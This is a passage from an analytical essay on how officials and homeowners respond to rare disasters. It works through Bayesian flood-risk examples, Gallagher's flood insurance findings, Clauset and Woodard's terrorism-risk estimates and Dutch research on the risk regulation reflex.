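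| Officials' estimates of the risk | About the same before and after a disaster | Too low before and too high after |
| A quiet year with time to spare | Officials deal with hazards they already know about | Officials still ignore them |
| Two similar disasters, one after a longer gap in reform | A bigger reform after the longer gap, if need has been building up | Reforms of about the same size |
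| Measures adopted | Mostly proposals that existed before | Mostly measures against a repeat of the same event |

A quiet year may be the most useful test of whether crowded agendas explain the neglect, because it doesn't depend on officials being honest about what they believed. If lack of time was the obstacle, a legislature with little else to do should work through its backlog of flood and earthquake bills. Organised opponents could still block the bills in a quiet year, so it would be important to rule that out.

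None of these tests is perfect. An official who misjudges the risk may also use an old proposal because it is the only one available. Friction can also magnify a misjudgement, so the finding that change is more abrupt at later stages shows that friction matters, but not that officials see the risk accurately.

Some of the earlier cases fit one explanation better than the other. Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima looks like the result of a policy window, because officials revived an older plan despite a fairly reassuring safety review. The FAA apparently failed to review its helicopter chart for the area near Reagan airport, possibly because its staff were too busy. But the staff who did examine close encounters there mainly looked for broken rules, and if that was the wrong thing to look for, more time would not have helped.

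## When a strong reaction is reasonable learning

A town council that acts only after a flood may have learned something from it. Nobody can observe the chance of a flood directly, so the council has to estimate it, and a flood can raise that estimate even if the underlying risk hasn't changed. The higher estimate would be a better reason to act than a jump in attention.

### How much one disaster should change an estimate

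How much a council can reasonably learn from one flood depends on how much it already knew. Suppose floods happen independently of one another at a constant but unknown yearly rate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a *Gamma distribution*, which has two numbers, a shape and a rate parameter. They work like a stock of earlier experience, so Gamma(1, 50) carries the same weight as having seen one flood in 50 years. After some more years, the best estimate of the yearly rate is:

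(shape + new floods) ÷ (rate parameter + new years)

A town with almost no records starts with Gamma(1, 50), which gives an estimated flood risk of 1 in 50 per year. After 40 years without a flood, the estimate falls to 1 in 90. If a flood comes the next year, the estimate almost doubles even though the river has not changed, rising to 2/91, or about 1 in 46.

A change of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a flood would do $1 billion of damage, and a levee that costs $6 million a year would halve the chance of one. Before the flood, the levee would seem to save about $5.6 million a year, so the town should turn it down. Afterward, it would seem to save $11 million a year, so the town should build it. Both decisions would be correct given what the town knew at the time, though a reporter would see neglect followed by a surge of action.

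A town with a long flood record learns much less from one flood. A Gamma(20, 1000) prior also gives an estimate of 1 in 50, but it is equivalent to a record of 20 floods in 1,000 years. One flood in the next year raises the estimate to 21/1001, an increase of only 5 percent. The levee's estimated savings rise from $10 million a year to $10.5 million. If this town waits for a flood before it builds the levee, what it learns from the flood does not justify the delay.

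Reasonable people can also react very differently to the same flood. Someone who starts with Gamma(0.5, 25) has the same first estimate of 1 in 50, but bases it on half as much experience. After 40 quiet years, this person's estimate is 1 in 130, and a flood then almost triples it to 1 in 44. The jump follows from knowing very little beforehand, even though it looks like panic.

Learning explains the surge after a disaster much better than it explains the neglect that follows. Ten quiet years after its flood, the first town's estimate is 2/101, only 10 percent below its peak. It would take 89 quiet years from the flood to return to 1 in 90. If a town loses interest within a few years, its people must have forgotten the flood or have some reason to think it is no longer much evidence about future floods.

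A disaster can also reveal that a defence does not work, as Hurricane Andrew did when it exposed shoddy construction in Florida. Quiet years should not weaken this lesson, because a badly built roof stays weak until someone repairs it.

### Flood insurance after a flood

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) used flood insurance purchases to examine how Americans learn about floods. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded, so if more people buy insurance after a flood, it is probably because they now think another flood is more likely.

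The main analysis covers communities in 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007. Gallagher counted a community as flooded if the president declared a flood disaster in its county and the government paid for damage to public property there. The analysis compares flooded communities with others in the same state and year, and with themselves in earlier years.

Flood insurance purchases showed no trend before a flood. The number of policies per person then rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood, peaked a year later at 9 percent above its earlier level, and declined steadily. After nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. At the peak, a community that started with 100 policies would have had about 109, and most households presumably did nothing different.

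The increase was about the same after floods that did a lot of costly damage as after floods that did little, so homeowners do not seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does. They also had little to learn about how often floods happen, because most American communities have decades of flood records and homeowners can look up their own property on a detailed public map. Their situation was more like that of the town with the long record than that of the town with almost none.

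Gallagher tested this by simulating what homeowners would have believed if they had used all the floods in their county since 1958. The formula was nearly the same as the one above, but it counted years with a flood rather than the number of floods. When every past year had equal weight, the simulated beliefs could not match both the size of the jump in purchases and the speed of the decline. The best-fitting versions gave old floods less weight than recent ones.

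An example shows what forgetting does. Both of these towns start with Gamma(1, 50), but the second gives each year's evidence a tenth less weight with every year that passes:

| Estimated yearly chance of a flood | Town that remembers everything | Town that forgets a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 40 quiet years | 1 in 90 | 1 in 60 |
| Just after a flood | 1 in 46 | 1 in 30 |
| Ten quiet years after the flood | 1 in 51 | 1 in 44 |
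| Thirty quiet years after the flood | 1 in 61 | 1 in 58 |

The forgetful town's estimate falls by a third in ten years and is almost back to its pre-flood level after thirty. The other town's estimate is still about 50 percent above its pre-flood level.

Giving old evidence less weight makes sense if the risk changes, for instance because developers have paved over the land upstream. Gallagher found little sign of such changes. The government had rarely changed its flood maps since it first drew them, and a flood in one year did not make a flood in the next year more or less likely.

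### Do people forget, or do they move away?

Awareness of a past flood can decline in a community because people move, even if no one forgets the flood. On average, about 5.5 percent of a county's population moved each year. If newcomers know only about the floods since they arrived, the share of residents who know about earlier floods falls as longtime residents leave. Gallagher found that a model of this kind could match the insurance data without assuming that anyone forgets.

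The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Purchases fell faster after a flood in communities with growing populations, which have more newcomers. But counties with a lot of migration should also have reacted more strongly to floods than counties with little, if their residents had less experience to draw on, and they did not. The data do not show which households dropped their policies, so Gallagher could not determine whether the explanation is correct.

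Governments may also lose knowledge of the last disaster when elections replace the people who remember it. But they can employ hydrologists and keep records, so they have less excuse than a new homeowner for not knowing what happened twenty years ago.

Homeowners also reacted to floods that had not reached them. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, flood insurance purchases rose by about 3 percent, a third of the increase in flooded communities. Local stations ran more than three times as many stories about floods when one had occurred in their market.

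If homeowners were using the news to learn about their own risk, they should have reacted most to floods in places like theirs. Gallagher tested this by matching each county with the county in the same television market that had the most similar flood history. Homeowners did not react more when the matched county flooded than when other counties did. This is hard to explain as learning, and it fits Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that news coverage affects disaster relief independently of the disaster's severity.

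Gallagher (2014) contrasts these homeowners with people who learned about a cluster of cancer cases in their area. An earlier study of that cluster found that a model in which people remember all past cases fitted well. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, whereas floods are spread over decades, so people may use evidence well only when it is recent.

Other evidence suggests that concern fades quickly. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?*, a 2014 study of 153 counties in Georgia, found that recent floods raised purchases only temporarily.

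However, most economists who study flood insurance think too few Americans have it, so the surge in purchases after a flood may bring some homeowners closer to the right decision, and the later decline may be the mistake. But the price for most homeowners is 30 to 40 percent above the damage they can expect, and some who buy because of a distant flood may not need the insurance.

### Was an attack as large as September 11 so unlikely?

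Estimating the chance of a very large terrorist attack is harder, because none as large as September 11 had happened before. Mueller and Stewart regarded it as an aberration, while many officials expected more like it. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used data on smaller attacks to judge between these views, much as hydrologists use records of ordinary floods to estimate the chance of an extreme one.

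Clauset and Woodard had records of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They first removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people according to their data, so that it could not influence the estimate. The largest remaining attack, the 2007 bombing of Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

They then fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people and calculated how likely each curve made at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York. They repeated this 10,000 times on random samples of the attacks, because a few large ones could have a big effect on the answer. The curves differ mainly in how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger:

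| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, attacks with ten or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, minimum number of deaths also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data could not show which curve was right, but under all of them September 11 was an unlucky event rather than a freak one. Clauset and Woodard got similar results using only attacks from before 2001, so a statistician in 1998 could have reached much the same estimate. This supports the premise that the risk was steady. It also suggests that the attacks should have changed the estimate little for anyone who had studied the pattern, but a great deal for officials who judged the danger by typical attacks.

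The historical estimates work out to one such attack worldwide every 90 to 340 years. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the increase in American security spending would pay for itself if three attacks on that scale were coming every four years and the spending stopped half of them. Even the highest historical estimate, one attack every 90 years, is about one-seventieth of that rate.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021. If terrorists continued to carry out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance was 19 to 46 percent. It fell to 4 to 12 percent with 400 attacks a year and rose to 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. A 46 percent chance over the decade is equivalent to about one such attack every 16 years, which is still far too few to justify the increase in spending. Officials had good reason to spend more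 after September 11, but on this evidence not nearly as much as they did.

We can infer very little about a nuclear bomb from these estimates, because the records contain nothing like one. The estimates also rest on the strong assumption that attacks everywhere come from a single stable process. The number of deadly attacks in the data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8 percent, so the mix of small and large attacks changed much less than their number did.

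*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past records alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard reply that attack sizes follow a remarkably smooth pattern worldwide, so small attacks may be a good guide to the chance of large ones. They admit that nobody knows why the pattern is so smooth. The Hamas attack of October 2023 fits their view fairly well, since its death toll falls in the gap between those of Sinjar and September 11.

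### The risk regulation reflex

September 11 is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often governments overreact. The Dutch government tried to find out how often they do. In 2010 its interior ministry held a conference called the Day of Risk, which gave rise to the term *risk regulation reflex* and to a programme on risks and responsibilities. The programme used the term for both a long-term trend towards ever stricter safety measures and a hasty response to an incident that leads to disproportionate measures (Van Tol, 2012, *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on the Risk Regulation Reflex*).

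*Building a different approach to risk* (Van Tol, 2010) gives two examples of hasty responses. After a fire at a detention centre made of temporary units, the government carried out a costly overhaul of stone prison buildings. After an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease at a flower show killed 28 people in 1999, new rules cost businesses and the government hundreds of millions of euros.

The programme's researchers proposed several causes. Helsloot and Schmidt (2012), in *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert*, blame officials for misunderstanding how the public sees risk, and experts for caring only about the risk they specialise in. A fire expert, for example, may never have to consider what else the money spent on fire safety could buy.

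Officials may be wrong about what the public wants. *Dutch Risk and Responsibility programme* (Van Tol, 2016) describes research in which most Dutch respondents were down-to-earth about risks, even some they had not chosen. Journalists and politicians often seemed to assume that people wanted complete safety. American state legislators similarly overestimated how much their constituents cared about disaster relief. But people may be calmer when they answer a survey than in the week after a fire.

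### Does the reflex exist?

In 2011 the ministry asked the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent advisory body, for its views. Politicians and civil servants told the council's researchers that they felt strong pressure to act after an incident. But the council's report, *Physical Safety* (van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues, 2012), found no solid evidence that incidents regularly led to excessive rules, and called the reflex an untested hypothesis.

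Most studies that claimed to demonstrate the reflex concerned Britain or the United States, and the Dutch ones relied on anecdotes. Van Asselt and colleagues also found examples that pointed the other way:

- **A military plane crash in 1996.** It killed 34 people. Years later the same type of plane still carried passengers, against official advice.
- **A chemical fire at Moerdijk in 2011.** Parliament held an emergency debate, but it asked only for a quick check of similar sites.
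- **A fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000 and a bar fire in Volendam in 2001.** The official inquiries asked for better supervision and enforcement, not new rules. The government did tighten its fireworks rules after Enschede, but later relaxed them.

The council also noted that the Dutch rulebook had grown fairly steadily, by about 2 percent a year for thirty years. If incidents caused most new rules, we might expect more uneven growth. This is weak evidence against the reflex, though, because a parliament has limited time, so a disaster could change which laws it passes without changing how many.

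Van Asselt and colleagues also questioned whether a reflex is necessarily bad. An animal that never reacted to danger would not live long, and a government that did nothing after a serious accident would also be failing. Reactions should be judged by whether they are proportionate.

### Twenty-three Dutch cases

The ministry later commissioned a more systematic study. Pröpper, Smulders and Litjens (2014), in *De risicoregelreflex ontleed*, examined 23 cases, most of them Dutch. They called a response an overreaction only if officials had both weighed it poorly and produced bad results. Six cases met this definition. In sixteen, officials had weighed the response properly, and in one they had acted hastily but the result was good.

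In that one case, pesticide gas in shipping containers had made some workers ill. In 2008 parliament demanded checks on 1,000 containers a year without knowing how large the risk was or what the checks would cost. The decision was hasty but turned out to be a good one, because the checks were fairly cheap and prompted companies to take more care.

A decision about railway signals is a better example of a change that learning does not obviously explain. In late 2011 the Dutch minister decided not to extend a system that stops trains from passing red signals. In April 2012 two trains collided in Amsterdam and one passenger died. The government then agreed to install the system at about 2,800 more signals for €112 million. It may have had a good reason, but its letter to parliament did not estimate the benefits or explain why the decision had changed.

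Ministers behaved differently after two mechanics died in a burning wind turbine in October 2013. Experts told reporters that such accidents were preventable, and members of parliament asked why there were no emergency plans. The ministers said they would wait for the investigations before discussing any measures.

Pröpper and colleagues compared the cases on 43 factors that might encourage or discourage an overreaction, and nine were significantly related to it. For example, all six overreactions had a strong lobby for government action, and officials were more likely to overreact if they had made promises early or felt short of time. The size of the risk and the amount of media attention made little difference.

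The finding about the media does not contradict the evidence that news coverage affects policy. Pröpper and colleagues chose from cases that had already attracted attention, so, as they acknowledge, they could not see what happens to incidents that hardly anyone hears about. They also cite an earlier study by Remco Roos, which found that politicians take up only a small share of the many incidents that get media attention, and overreact to only some of those.

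The results have other weaknesses. If the researchers used the usual 5 percent threshold, we would expect about two of the 43 factors to look significant by chance. None of the sixteen well-considered responses turned out badly, which is suspicious because even careful decisions sometimes do. The researchers may have been more willing to call a decision careful when they knew it had worked.

The 23 cases were not drawn at random, so six out of 23 is not an estimate of how often governments overreact. Still, most of the responses were not overreactions, even though the cases were selected to study overreaction. British evidence is a little less reassuring. *The Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme* (Van Tol, 2012) cites Simon Webb's study of crises over more than two decades, which found disproportionate measures in a significant number of them. Crises are also a selected group, so this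 finding does not give an overall rate either.

### Waiting before legislating

The simplest proposed remedy is to wait. The research institute of the Christian Democrats, a Dutch political party, suggested a six-month cooling-off period after an incident. Trappenburg and Schiffelers (2012), in *How to Escape the Vicious Circle*, also favour taking time. They considered making individuals more responsible for their own safety, having the government calculate which measures give the most safety for the money, and involving citizens in decisions, but thought each had serious disadvantages.

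There is little direct evidence on whether waiting works. Pröpper and colleagues found that officials had calm and space to decide more often in cases without an overreaction. But officials may simply find it easier to stay calm when nobody is lobbying for a bad idea.

Delay also does harm if the government has been neglecting a known danger. When a policy window closes within months, a rule that delays legislation past that point will stop good laws as well as bad ones. One compromise is to allow temporary measures immediately, like the FAA's brief ban on curbside check-in after September 11, and postpone the permanent decision.

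The length of the delay should probably depend on what the government expects to find out. It makes sense to wait for an investigation that could change the decision, but less sense to wait for people to calm down when officials already have a well-tested proposal, as Kerr County did. Even then, the government may not use what it learns during a delay. Germany, for example, closed eight reactors in 2011 after a fairly reassuring safety review.

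Officials in the Dutch cases also tried other ways of resisting pressure. Some commissioned research before making promises, and some stated the cost of a measure openly, so that people had to consider whether the extra safety was worth it. In Wijchen, the council decided to build houses above a high-pressure gas pipeline and told buyers about the small extra risk so they could decide for themselves. Pröpper and colleagues recommended putting such cases in a database for officials. These methods seem sensible, but nobody has compared governments that use them with governments that do not.

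### Expiry dates and longer commitments

Another remedy is to give an emergency law an expiry date, so that it ends unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of finding time and votes from opponents who want to repeal the law to supporters who want to keep it.

Expiry dates on American laws have had mixed results. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004. After September 11, it set expiry dates for some of the new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, but it made most of those powers permanent in 2006. An expiry date forces a decision, but two examples cannot show whether it usually leads to a better one.

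A review could easily lead to a worse decision if legislators treat a few quiet years as proof that the danger has passed. In the town with few records, ten quiet years should lower the estimated risk by only about 10 percent. Quiet years are even harder to interpret if the law may have prevented a disaster. A review would be more useful if the legislature had to publish its risk estimate when it passed the law and explain any change when deciding whether to renew it.

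Where people tend to neglect a danger as their memories fade, a longer commitment may be the better remedy. Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that people who buy it after a flood keep it. This would probably help homeowners who underestimate the risk in quiet years, though less than it might seem, because most of them pay more in premiums than the flood damage they can expect.
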